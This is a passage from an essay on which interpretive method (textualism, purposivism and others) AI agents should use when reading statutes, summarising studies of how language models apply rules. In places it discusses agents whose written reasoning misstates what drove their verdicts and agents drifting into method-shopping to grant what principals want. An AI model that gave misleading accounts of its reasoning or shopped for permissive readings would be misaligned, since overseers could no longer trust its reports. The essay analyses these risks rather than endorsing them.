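After splitting in *Bostock*, the Supreme Court's textualists agreed in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026). A transgender girl challenged a state law that kept her off girls' school teams. She relied on Title IX, a 1972 statute that bans discrimination "on the basis of sex" in federally funded education. Kavanaugh, writing for six justices, held that "sex" in Title IX means biological sex and that schools may limit girls' teams on that basis. He called *Bostock* "not relevant" because the statute and the setting were so different. According to Education Week (2026), the three liberal justices also agreed that her Title IX claim failed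 and rejected the argument from *Bostock*.

Gorsuch joined Kavanaugh's opinion but added that *Bostock* supported the result. He explained that nobody in *Bostock* had doubted that firing someone because of sex is discrimination, whereas here the Supreme Court had to decide whether a single-sex team is discrimination at all. He concluded that it isn't, because Title IX and its regulations expressly allow separate living facilities and teams.

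This difference in reasoning didn't matter for the sports question, but it could for others. Suppose a college asks an agent whether it may expel a student for being gay. Expelling a student looks much more like firing an employee than like running a girls' team, so Gorsuch's reasoning suggests Title IX forbids the expulsion. Kavanaugh's remark that *Bostock* is irrelevant to school sports helps the agent much less.

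Textualists split again in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The Court had to decide whether a law on economic emergencies that lets the president "regulate . . . importation" also lets him impose tariffs. Roberts held that it does not, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that Gorsuch, Barrett and the three liberals joined him. He wrote that the government could not point to any statute in which Congress had used "regulate" to authorise a tax. Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented, as they had in *Bostock*. They thought that excluding tariffs made the law nonsensical (quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*).

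Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion about the major questions doctrine, as Dorsey & Whitney's *Feb 20 Supreme Court Update* notes. Under that doctrine, the executive needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. In *Bostock*, Gorsuch had refused to let the importance of a result count against what he saw as the statute's plain words. His two positions are compatible because the doctrine concerns the powers of government, while *Bostock* concerned the duties of employers. But an agent could not derive that distinction from the instruction to use textualism.

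Gorsuch, a Trump appointee, voted in both cases for results that many conservatives disliked. Textualism may have constrained him more than we would expect from Brudney and Baum's averages, but the other textualists did not reach the same answers.

### What "use textualism" leaves open

*Textualism's Defining Moment* (Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia, 2023) documents the choices that regularly divide modern textualists and argues that textualism currently doesn't clearly settle them. The table lists the choices that matter most in the cases above. The justices in *Bostock* agreed only on the first choice.

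| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Date of meaning | When the legislature passed the law | Now |
| Reader | An ordinary member of the public | Someone who also knows settled legal meanings |
| Unit of meaning | Each word, then the combination | The whole phrase as people use it |
| What to hold fixed when testing for a cause | Traits described without reference to sex, such as "attracted to men" | Traits such as sexual orientation |
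| Expected applications | Ignore them | Treat them as evidence of meaning |
| Social context and consequences | Ignore them if the words are clear | Use them to decide what the words mean |
| Later bills and official practice | Ignore them | Treat them as evidence of meaning |
| Important or surprising results | Apply the words as usual | Require clearer words |
| Legislative history | Never consult it | Consult it if the words are unclear |

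Depending on these choices, two agents that both follow the instruction to use textualism can reach different answers about the truck. The example stipulated only how an ordinary reader would use the word "vehicle". An agent that reads whole phrases in their social context might ask what "no vehicles in the park" conveyed to the townspeople of 1950, who were used to seeing captured guns and other war relics on public display. It could reasonably decide that they took the rule to be about driving and parking, and book the truck. An agent that combined the dictionary definitions of the individual words would refuse.

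Nine choices with two answers each give 512 possible versions of textualism. Many of the choices are correlated, and most will not matter for a given statute, so an agent needs to tell apart far fewer versions. But there is still more than one, which complicates any scheme for weighing textualism against other methods. A developer who wants a single method for predictability therefore also has to write the choices down.

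A written list also needs an order of priority. Suppose the list requires the agent to read whole phrases as people used them at the time of enactment and to respect settled legal meanings. Gorsuch and Kavanaugh could probably both accept those rules. But in *Bostock*, Kavanaugh thought the everyday sense of the phrase supported one result, while Gorsuch thought the settled legal meaning of "because of" supported the opposite one. The agent would therefore also need to know which rule prevails when they conflict.

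## How do AI models read rules, and can they be told which method to use?

A developer who writes down a method, lists its choices and ranks them may still not know whether the agent will read statutes that way. Finding out takes experiments, and so does learning how an agent reads when nobody has given it a method. Researchers have run several on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents. Few of the rules in these experiments were statutes, and models change quickly, so it matters which rules and models they used.

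### Text against purpose

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) reports the experiments closest to the truck problem. The rules included a ban on vehicles in a park, and each rule came with a stated purpose and four cases. In one example, a restaurant forbids dogs so that noisy pets won't disturb its customers. A guest with a noisy dog violates both the text and the purpose, a guest with no pet violates neither, a guest with a well-behaved service dog violates only the text, and a guest with a squawking parrot violates only the purpose. People and models rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the guest had broken the rule.

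Nunes and colleagues first tested 115 people and four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B). To check that the models weren't repeating published answers, they wrote new cases after the models' training had ended. In the new cases, breaking a rule's text raised the models' ratings by roughly 2.6 to 3.5 points, and defeating its purpose raised them by roughly 2.4 to 3.2. Both people and models gave the text a little less weight in the new cases than in the old ones, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain.

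They then tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 with several versions of the instructions. Text had a larger effect than purpose in every version, with estimates between 1.75 and 2.72 for text and between 0.8 and 1.19 for purpose. Both affected how the models read rules, as they do for people, so the models were neither strictly textualist nor strictly purposivist.

The last models in the study, all available by early July 2026, were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS 120B. Developers can set how much these models reason before they answer, and Nunes and colleagues ran each model 60 times at low, medium and high effort. Text and purpose mattered at every level. More reasoning made no detectable difference to three models, but it moved GPT-OSS and Claude Sonnet 5 slightly towards purpose. The estimated effect of text on Claude Sonnet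 5 fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort. A developer could cause this small shift by changing a setting that seems unrelated to legal method.

Nunes and colleagues examined a small sample of the models' written reasoning, much of it from GPT-OSS. This reasoning relied mainly on the text, even in cases where the guest had defeated only the purpose, and it seldom mentioned purpose. But purpose did affect the verdicts, so if this pattern holds more widely, someone who reads an agent's reasoning to check which method it used could easily be misled.

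These rules were much simpler than statutes. Each was about a sentence long, and the researchers told the models its purpose. The town council's ordinance is only "no vehicles in the park", so the agent would have to work out the purpose itself.

### How much do models disagree?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language for training a model. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues rewrote 56 of these principles as rules for a chatbot's replies, such as "Your response must minimize long-term risks for humanity." They then asked five open models from 2024 and 2025 (Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3-70B, Gemma 2-27B and Gemma 3-27B) whether replies in real conversations complied.

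He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. For one reply and one rule, let *p* be the share of the judges who give a particular answer. The entropy is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over the answers that at least one judge gave. Suppose five models judge whether the army truck would break the ordinance, and three say yes and two say no. The entropy is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4), or about 0.97. The possible results for five judges are as follows.

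| Split among the five judges | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.97 |

A rule's score is the average over many replies. If the five judges agreed on half the replies and split three to two on the rest, the rule would score about 0.49. The score doesn't measure whether the judges are right, since five models that all make the same mistakes produce a score of 0.

When the researchers specified no method, the models were not unanimous about more than half of the replies for 20 of the 56 rules. Agreement was lowest for a rule that a reply must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", with the models not unanimous about 94 per cent of the replies and an average entropy of 0.81. One likely reason is that most conversations have nothing to do with equality. A soup recipe neither recognises nor denies a right to equality, and the rule leaves open whether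 silence is a breach.

He and colleagues also tested which way the models leaned by default. They gave each model a "narrow" instruction, modelled on textualism, and a "broad" one, modelled on purposivism. For the replies on which the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, they checked which verdict the model had given with no instruction. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average. The lean was strongest for rules such as minimising existential risks to humanity, while most of the models read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism more narrowly. If a developer doesn't specify a method, the model will therefore still use one, and it may change from rule to rule.

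### What happens when someone names a method?

AI models can decide the same cases thousands of times under different instructions, which Supreme Court justices are unlikely to do. In one study, researchers wrote twelve interpretive strategies. Two were instructions to read rules narrowly or broadly, and the other ten came from canons of construction in a handbook that Scalia co-wrote. The narrow and broad instructions changed many verdicts in all five models tested, so telling a model which method to use does affect its verdicts.

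It also usually made the models agree more. To reduce computing costs, the researchers tested this on only five rules, with 5,000 replies for each. The table shows the average entropy.

| Rule, in short | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
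| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Across twelve strategies and five rules, disagreement fell in 55 of the 60 combinations, though sometimes by less than the margin of error. No strategy was best for every rule. The narrow instruction worked better for two rules and the broad one for the other three. On the rule about human control, the models disagreed slightly more with the broad instruction than with no instruction.

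These results probably overstate how much the strategies help. He and colleagues picked the five rules that had caused the most disagreement without a strategy, so there was plenty of room for improvement. If the models already agreed about a rule, a strategy could only have kept the agreement or broken it. The researchers found some sign of this within the five rules. For the rule about humanity's benefit, all but one of the strategies, on average, added more disagreement to the replies the models had agreed on than they removed from the others.

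Even the best strategies left a lot of disagreement between models, and some of the paper's other figures suggest why. The researchers also gave all twelve strategies to a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, and measured how much its verdicts varied. The equality rule, which had divided the five models more than any other, was the most stable of the 56, with a maximum entropy of about 0.03. The models' disagreement about it must therefore have come mostly from something other than the choice between these strategies. Across all the rules, the highest average entropy between strategies was 0.36, and at least 19 rules scored higher than that between models. The comparison is rough, because several of the twelve strategies are very similar, which lowers the entropy between strategies. But it suggests that changing an agent's underlying model could change more of its readings than rewriting its method.

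Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study of contract advice that found a much larger gap between models. The researchers asked five models whether someone should break a contract when a better opportunity comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9 per cent of the time. The models were giving advice, not reading a statute, but a person who relied on either one would have had little reason to suspect that the other gave different advice.

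The "narrow" instruction tells the model to apply a rule "exactly as written, using common dictionary definitions". That is closer to Gorsuch's textualism in *Bostock* than to Kavanaugh's, and perhaps closer still to the literalism that both justices rejected. The "broad" instruction lets the model depart from the literal text when that serves the rule's goal better. None of the 42 appeals judges in Gluck and Posner's survey would go that far. Models can evidently tell these two extremes apart, but it is much less clear whether they could keep to one of the finer versions of textualism. None of the twelve strategies corresponds to intentionalism or dynamic interpretation.

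There is some evidence that models take an instruction about method too far. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Its six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions in cases where a legal rule conflicted with justice. People balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to do justice. Asking for reasons had little effect. Asking the models to predict what judges would decide, instead of deciding for themselves, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

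If models treat legal methods in the same way, an agent told to be a purposivist might ignore the text, which almost no real purposivist does. The developer would need to say how much weight the text should get and check that the agent gives it that weight.

### Can a model be both "formalist" and "broad"?

Katz and Zamir call their models formalist, and Posner and Saran (2025) reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4o in *Judge AI*. They gave it an experiment that 31 US federal judges had already taken. (Eric Posner is a law professor at the University of Chicago, not the former judge who surveyed the appeals judges with Gluck.) The task was to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The versions varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while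 sympathy did not. Sympathy influenced the human judges, at least slightly. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to behave more like the judges.

In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a further experiment on which state's law should govern a dispute. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made factual or legal errors, whereas the AI models applied the governing rules without a mistake. *Silicon Formalism*, the paper on this experiment, tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on a case about a car accident. It counted any departure from the law as an error, but some of the legal tests were flexible standards that give judges discretion, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate.

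Posner doubts that formalism makes models better judges. He pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. He thinks models behave this way because they learn from the "official story" of published opinions, which leaves out much of what influences judges. The appeals judges who described canons as "window dressing" would probably agree.

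This is compatible with He and colleagues' finding that models leaned towards broad readings, because the researchers were measuring different things. A formalist in Posner's sense applies the law without regard to sympathy for the parties. A model with a broad lean in He and colleagues' sense follows a rule's purpose over its literal words when the two conflict. A model can do both. Suppose the veterans tell the agent that they are all over eighty and that this will be their last ceremony. A formalist agent would ignore that, but it could still either refuse the truck because a truck is a vehicle or book it because a parked truck disturbs nobody.

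The studies also used different materials. Posner and Saran's problems had an answer in precedent or in a fairly definite legal rule. Many of He and colleagues' rules set vague goals, such as minimising risks to humanity, and so had few words to take literally. Nunes and colleagues tested rules whose clear words conflicted with a clear purpose, and found that models gave weight to both. Of the three, their result is the best guide to how an agent without instructions would apply the park ordinance.

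For an agent, indifference to sympathy may well be an advantage, because its principal could otherwise get permission by telling a sad story.

### Does the wording of the question matter?

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots what "landscaping" ordinarily means. The case was about whether a contractor's insurance covered his work installing a trampoline in a family's garden. Newsom reasoned that models learn from an enormous range of ordinary writing, so they should be able to predict how ordinary people use words. If he is right, models could be very useful to a textualist.

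Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, argue that judges should not put questions about ordinary meaning directly to chatbots. They showed that extremely subtle changes in the wording of a question can reverse the answer. They worry about "prejudiced prompting", in which a judge, perhaps without realising it, words the question to get a particular answer. The risk is probably greater with an agent, because its principal often wants a particular answer and can keep rewording the request until the agent gives it.

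*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) raises an even more basic objection. It argues that any computer can put words on a page, but nobody has plausibly explained what else would make a model's words a legitimate act of legal interpretation. This is a serious problem for a court that relies on a chatbot. An agent needs legitimacy less because its reading binds nobody, but it does need to be reliable.

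*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested reliability on a larger scale, asking GPT-4 and 14 open models about 138 imaginary insurance disputes in nine ways each. Some rewordings were trivial, such as replacing "yes or no" with "no or yes", or swapping the order of two options. Others asked whether the customer was *not* covered, or whether the model disagreed with a statement. The answers varied with the phrasing and with the model's family and size. They correlated at best moderately with the answers 1,338 Americans gave about the same disputes.

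Nunes and colleagues got much better results. They tested GPT-5 Mini and the other three models of that group with four versions of the general instructions, and also reversed the rating scale. The correlation with people's average ratings never fell below 0.775, and its median was about 0.91. Newer models may account for part of the difference. The cases probably matter too, since Purushothama and colleagues asked about borderline words, such as whether a satnav is a car "accessory", whereas Nunes and colleagues used cases such as a service dog, which is clearly a dog. Nunes and colleagues also averaged over many runs. A model can have a stable average preference for text over purpose and still change its answer to a particular question when someone rewords it. This matters for an agent because it gives only one answer when it has to book a truck or refuse.

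In Nunes and colleagues' study, telling models how long they had to answer did change how some of them applied rules. People rely more on a rule's purpose when they have to answer within four seconds, and more on its text when they have to wait. The researchers told models about these time limits, though the models' actual time did not change. The answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 were unaffected. But Gemini Pro 1.5 judged that breaking only the text broke the rule in 70 per cent of cases when told to reflect for 15 seconds, and in 54 per cent when told it had four seconds. The time limits also affected all four later models tested, two in the way they affect people and two differently. A principal who adds "I need this quickly" to a request might unintentionally change how the agent reads the law.

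The other rules on the page can have a similar effect. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models a simplified version of the 57 rules that OpenAI publishes for its own models. Two of the six, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were from the second half of 2026. Each model judged 500 conversations, sometimes checking one rule at a time and sometimes all 57 together. The verdicts differed significantly between the two conditions for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, depending on the model, and the model was almost always more lenient when given the full set. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent to try giving a ten-year-old melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach of the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no breach of any rule when given all 57.

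Lawyers also read each provision in light of the whole statute, so a change of verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. But a lawyer would be expected to say which other provision changed the verdict, and would sometimes find that the context makes a rule stricter. Liao and colleagues' models changed their verdicts without explaining why, and nearly always in the same direction.

The verdict on a whole set of rules contradicted the separate verdicts more often as the number of rules grew, in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations with two rules and 40 to 80 per cent with 57. Some of that increase is expected because more checks create more chances for error. If a model wrongly reported a breach in 2 per cent of separate checks, and the errors were independent, it would report at least one breach in 68 per cent of conversations after 57 checks. But this doesn't explain why models treated the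 same rule more leniently when they checked it alongside others.

Requiring a model to give a verdict on every rule before an overall one made three of the six models more consistent, including GPT-5.6 Luna, but made Claude Haiku 5.5 and one other less consistent. Extra training worked better for Gemma 4, cutting its rate of contradictions from 71 to 38 per cent, and rewriting the rules also helped. Without such measures, an agent that reads the whole town code at once may well be more willing to book the truck than one that checks each section separately, even if both have the same instructions about method.

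## Should an agent commit to a single method?

A hint about time that had nothing to do with the law changed how several models applied a rule. A developer could respond to such shifts by committing the agent to one method. That means choosing the method in advance, writing down the finer choices within it, and training the agent to use it on every statute and for every principal. Testers could then measure any shifts against that method, though the commitment would not prevent them.

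### The case for fixing a method

A fixed method helps people plan. If the veterans know the agent is a textualist, they will ask the council for permission before they plan a ceremony around the truck.

Committing to a single method also makes the agent easier to audit. An auditor can check each decision against a declared method, whereas if the agent may use any method, the auditor can find one that fits almost any decision. Reading the agent's explanations may not be enough, since Nunes and colleagues found that purpose affected models' verdicts even when their reasoning seldom mentioned it. A better test would use pairs of cases that differ only in text or only in purpose, to see whether the agent's answers change as the method requires.

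Finally, commitment prevents the agent from shopping for a method that gives the answer its principal wants. Suppose that on doubtful requests each of the four methods has an even chance of permitting the act, independently of the others. An agent that always uses the same method will permit half of these requests, while an agent that acts whenever at least one method permits it will permit 15 out of 16. Real methods agree more often than that, so the gap would be smaller, but shopping can only add permissions. A model trained to be helpful could drift into shopping without any bad faith.

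All of this supports having a fixed method, but not any particular one.

### Textualism: notice and restraint

The text is the only evidence everyone has. The citizens who think the truck an eyesore can read the sign at the park gate, but few of them will have read the council's minutes, and they may disagree about what the ban is for. Scalia's argument from restraint also applies to agents, since a principal would find it harder to persuade a textualist agent with a story about what the council really wanted. Ordinary meaning did little to restrain the justices Brudney and Baum studied, but those justices chose their interpretive tools case by case, which a committed agent could not do.

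Kieffaber's *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* takes the argument from notice to an extreme. He imagines a new democracy in 2030 where human legislators write the laws, a language model called Judge.AI is the only judge, and there is hardly any need for lawyers. Citizens can describe what they plan to do and ask Judge.AI whether it is legal, and it will give the same answer if the state later prosecutes them.

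Kieffaber argues that predictability is the only ultimate aim of textualism. Textualists also appeal to democracy, but he replies that a majority can vote for anything, including the loss of its own freedom, so freedom and good laws cannot be the aim of democracy. In his view, that leaves only predictability. Human judges make the law less predictable because they are biased, make mistakes and disagree about words with no settled meaning. Judge.AI would have no bias, make almost no mistakes and settle each unclear word the same way every time. Kieffaber concludes that anyone who values textualism only for its predictability should welcome Judge.AI, though he does not argue that it would be good. He calls people who recoil from it "textualist until", meaning that they follow the text until something they care about more is at stake.

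The conclusion follows if predictability is all that textualists want, but that premise is doubtful. Democracies can pass bad laws, but that doesn't mean people value democracy only for making law predictable. A dictator who published a clear code and kept to it would be very predictable, and most textualists would still object that nobody had elected him.

Kieffaber also concedes that Judge.AI could decide unclear cases by any method, even by tossing a coin, as long as it announced the answer in advance and never changed it. So predictability alone gives no reason to prefer textualism to the other methods.

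Unlike Judge.AI, an agent cannot bind a court, and the veterans' neighbours may never consult it. The neighbours would learn nothing from a coin toss announced to the veterans, but they can read the ordinance for themselves. Their access to the text is a better reason to commit to textualism than the one Kieffaber gives.

### Purposivism: harm within the letter of the law

Suppose a delivery company asks the agent to fly loud cargo drones across the park at head height all day. A textualist agent might well agree, since the 1931 ruling on stolen vehicles suggests that an aircraft is not a "vehicle". A purposivist agent would refuse, because the drones would threaten the quiet and safety the ban is meant to protect.

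Loopholes like this matter more once people have AI to search for them. Kieffaber uses the example of Max Cady, the villain of the film *Cape Fear*, who studies criminal law in prison and then terrorises a man while staying within the law. Similarly, a company could submit thousands of shady schemes to Judge.AI until one came back as legal.

A purposivist agent may start enforcing its own idea of good behaviour. Lawfare's workshop report argues that law is a better source of constraints for AI than morality, partly because elected legislatures enact it and partly because it is more precise. A purposivist agent keeps these advantages if the statute states its purpose or there is clear evidence of it. But the park ordinance is only five words long, and without our stipulation the agent would have to supply the purpose itself. If it chose something as broad as "public enjoyment of the park",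 it could refuse almost anything. A developer could instead leave harmful but lawful requests to a separate rule against causing harm, and say openly that this rule isn't law.

### Intentionalism: fidelity to the legislature

People already expect an agent to follow instructions as the speaker meant them. Fallon gives the example of two parents who agree to ground their daughter Carol for two weeks. Neither mentions church or music lessons, but both assume she may still go. If Carol asks one of them about her music lesson, the right answer depends on that shared assumption, not on the literal meaning of "grounded". An intentionalist would have the agent interpret statutes the same way, by carrying out what the people's representatives meant.

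Fallon does not think the comparison works for legislatures, which seldom have a shared intention. He concludes that in hard cases interpreters invent an intention or purpose, and that their real disagreement is about which invention would best support the legitimacy of courts and government.

Textualists also have their own view of what it means for courts to be faithful. Amy Coney Barrett, whom Kieffaber quotes, suggested before she joined the Supreme Court that textualists see courts as "faithful agents of the people rather than of Congress". Manning objected that relying heavily on legislative history gives legal force to documents that never went through the lawmaking process. The town council's minutes are such a document, because the council voted only for the five words.

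### Dynamic interpretation: statutes older than the conduct

Statutes can also acquire effects that nobody chose. Sunstein and Vermeule (2003), in *Interpretation and Institutions*, imagine a decades-old statute that bans any food colour additive that "causes cancer". New tests can detect very weak carcinogens, so many potential additives now fall under the ban. Some pose no more risk than eating two peanuts that contain a natural toxin at a level the government allows. A company that wants to sell one of these additives argues that applying the ban would be absurd and would not make food safer.

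A textualist agent working for the company would probably refuse to help bring the additive to market. A dynamic interpreter could agree to help because the science has changed, and a purposivist might agree because the statute's aim was safer food. These last two methods give different answers when the aim itself is out of date, because only the dynamic interpreter can set it aside. An AI agent will often have to apply old statutes in new settings, if only because the drafters assumed that a human would fill in the required forms.

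### Which method suits this interpreter?

Sunstein and Vermeule think these arguments cannot settle the matter because each appeals to a value that most people share. Claims about democracy or legitimacy are so abstract that they fit any reasonable method, and a court cannot use them to decide whether something that poses a tiny risk of cancer "causes cancer". Sunstein (2014) argues similarly in *There Is Nothing that Interpretation Just Is* that the idea of interpretation does not make any one approach to a constitution mandatory. Defenders of an approach therefore have to show that it would make the constitutional order better.

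Sunstein and Vermeule would ask how well a particular interpreter can use a method, and how other people will respond to it. Suppose reading the text alone leads to 100 wrong answers in 1,000 hard cases. An interpreter who also studies the whole legislative history with care might reduce that to 70, while one who skims it for helpful quotations might increase it to 120. The first should use the history and the second should read only the text, even if they agree entirely about democracy.

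This is why a method that suits judges may not suit other interpreters. For example, Katyal (2001) argued that Congress should interpret the Constitution in ways that courts should not, because Congress and courts are different kinds of institutions.

The severity of errors matters as well as their number. If the agent wrongly refuses to book the truck, the veterans lose some time while they ask the council. If it wrongly refuses to file a claim for a tax credit before the deadline, its principal may lose the money, whereas if it had filed a bad claim, an official could have rejected it. So refusing when in doubt is not always the cautious policy.

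An agent can read a whole legislative record in seconds, much faster than a judge and a few clerks could. This weakens the objection that legislative history takes too long to study and tempts readers to pick out the passages that suit them. Speed doesn't solve the problem of remarks that legislators planted in the record to influence courts. An agent that reads quickly may also still read badly. Liao and colleagues found that models judged rules more leniently when they had many to consider at once.

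On the other hand, an agent has no mandate to update the law. A judge who does so holds a public office and usually has to give reasons, and a higher court or the legislature can reverse the result. An agent would do so in private, in thousands of separate conversations. The institutional argument therefore counts heavily against dynamic interpretation as an agent's fixed method, and gives an agent more reason than a busy judge has to consult legislative history. It doesn't settle the choice between text and purpose, which depends largely on how reliably the agent can identify a statute's purpose.

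Judge Richard Posner complained in *Reply* that Sunstein and Vermeule had offered no feasible way to study empirical questions about interpretive methods, and that their praise for formalism had no empirical basis. Sunstein and Vermeule answered in *Interpretive Theory in Its Infancy* that they had identified some of those questions and that his disagreements with them were "more rhetorical than real". Posner's complaint about feasibility is fair for judges but has less force for AI, because a developer can have an agent decide thousands of cases under each method and count the errors.

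But counting errors requires knowing the right answers, and when the methods disagree, the right answer depends on which method is correct. Vermeule's later book *Judging Under Uncertainty* offers a partial way around this problem. According to a review, *Judicial Interpretation in the Cost-Benefit Crucible*, he thought it might be possible to set aside the ultimate goal of interpretation if judges should in practice use the same techniques whatever that goal is. For example, even an intentionalist might tell someone who handles legislative history badly to rely on the text. This argument is less helpful for a skilled agent, because the better an agent is at every method, the more the choice between them depends on the values Vermeule hoped to set aside.

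### The truck under each commitment

The table shows what an agent committed to each method would do about the truck, on the evidence stipulated earlier.

| Fixed method | Decision | What would reverse it | How a principal could exploit the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textualism | Refuse | An amendment to the ordinance | Find something harmful that the words don't cover |
| Purposivism | Book | A plan to drive the truck around the park | Suggest a purpose that suits the plan |
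| Intentionalism | Refuse | Minutes that welcome military displays | Quote one councillor's helpful remark |
| Dynamic interpretation | Book | Later laws that discourage memorials | Present private values as public ones |

A fixed method makes an agent predictable only to people who have the evidence the method uses. Suppose 300 towns have copied the ordinance. A textualist agent can give them all the same answer after reading five words. An intentionalist agent needs 300 sets of minutes, may reach different answers in neighbouring towns, and needs a fallback for any town that has lost its records.

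### Wrong everywhere at once

If the developer fixes the wrong method, every copy of the agent will make the same mistakes. Suppose the developer is 60 per cent confident in textualism and 40 per cent confident in purposivism. A committed textualist agent refuses the truck in all 300 towns, so it has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong in every one of them. That is an average of 120 mistakes. An agent that chose a method at random for each town, using the same percentages, would make about 120 mistakes if textualism is right and 180 if purposivism is, for an average of 144. Commitment produces fewer mistakes on average but risks a much larger failure. (Decision theorists add that mistakes are not all equally serious, which is a reason not to act only on the likeliest theory.)

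One reply is that a uniform mistake is easier to find and correct. A single successful complaint can reveal the problem in all 300 towns, and a single change to the agent can fix it. But wrongful refusals are harder to find than wrongful permissions. The council will notice if the agent books an unlawful truck, but if the agent refuses a lawful one, the veterans may just hold their ceremony without it, and no court will hear about the refusal. A developer who commits to one method should therefore record the refusals that another method would have reversed, and have a lawyer review a sample.

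### Exploiting a known method

Anyone who knows an agent's method can design requests to get past it. Suppose a principal submits 1,000 versions of a harmful scheme, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of exploiting a gap in the law. The chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99 per cent. A literalist agent is especially vulnerable, because the principal can see exactly which words to avoid.

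Kieffaber replies that rich people with good lawyers already do this, and that Judge.AI would give everyone else the same help. He also expects a "culture of amendment", in which well-meaning people would look for loopholes before crooks found them, and the legislature would close them. He adds that keeping the boundary vague would not necessarily help, because uncertainty deters some wrongdoers but leads others to think they might get away with it.

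The reply that a legislature can amend a bad law depends on how fast the legislature works. Kieffaber considers "no vehicles in the park" a terribly written law, and would enforce such laws as written until somebody fixed them. A town council could add an exception for memorials, or a ban on drones, at its next meeting. Congress is much slower, and Kieffaber concedes that people would suffer while waiting for an amendment.

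Keeping the method secret would be a poor defence, since it would give up the benefits of notice and a determined principal could work out the method by trial and error. Judge.AI has to say whether each scheme is legal, but an agent can notice that it has seen 40 versions of the same request and decline to consider any more. It can also refuse to help with something it believes to be lawful. Switching from textualism to purposivism would change the principal's tactics but not remove the problem, because the other methods also have weaknesses, as the table shows.

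### Departing from the courts

An agent committed to a single method will sometimes disagree with the court that has the final say. Before *King v. Burwell*, an agent that read "established by the State" strictly would have wrongly told people on federal exchanges that they were not eligible for tax credits. Before *Bostock*, an employer who relied on an agent using Kavanaugh's version of textualism would have lost in court.

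The agent can avoid some of these conflicts by treating settled rulings as part of the law and using its fixed method only on open questions. Judge.AI would ignore precedent, but it has no court above it. On open questions, the agent can tell its principal which method it used and that a court might use another. That warning helps the veterans, who can then go to the council. It is less useful when the agent has to act without asking anyone, and it doesn't help third parties harmed by a mistake.

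How often an agent would need such warnings depends on the courts. If the local court always uses one method, a developer who picks a different one is choosing answers the court would reject whenever the two methods lead to different results. If its judges change methods from case to case, no fixed method would always match theirs, so the developer has less reason to give up a predictable one.

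## Do courts bind themselves to a method?

Some courts use one method in every case because they treat their own rulings about method as binding. Lawyers call this practice methodological stare decisis, and such a ruling a methodological precedent. An ordinary precedent concerns what one law means. If a state's highest court holds that the park ordinance covers a truck on a pedestal, that settles the veterans' question but is little help with a statute on fishing licences. Suppose the court also holds that judges may read the minutes or debates behind a law only if its words are unclear. That ruling is a methodological precedent if later judges must follow it whatever law they are reading.

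American courts have kept an old result while abandoning the method that produced it, and they have also done the reverse.

Scholars long doubted that a court with several judges could agree on a single method, largely because the US Supreme Court never has. Gluck (2010), in *The States as Laboratories of Statutory Interpretation*, pointed out that state courts handle about 98 per cent of American litigation and that hardly anyone had studied how they read statutes. She examined more than 1,100 cases from the highest courts of Oregon, Wisconsin, Michigan, Texas and Connecticut, mostly from the decade to July 2009, and interviewed justices from each court. In Texas and Connecticut, the legislature had also tried to prescribe a method. The court treated its statements about method as binding in every state but Connecticut, where the evidence was mixed. Gluck wanted to show that such agreement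 is possible, for which one state would have been enough, and she did not claim that the five were typical.

### Oregon's three steps

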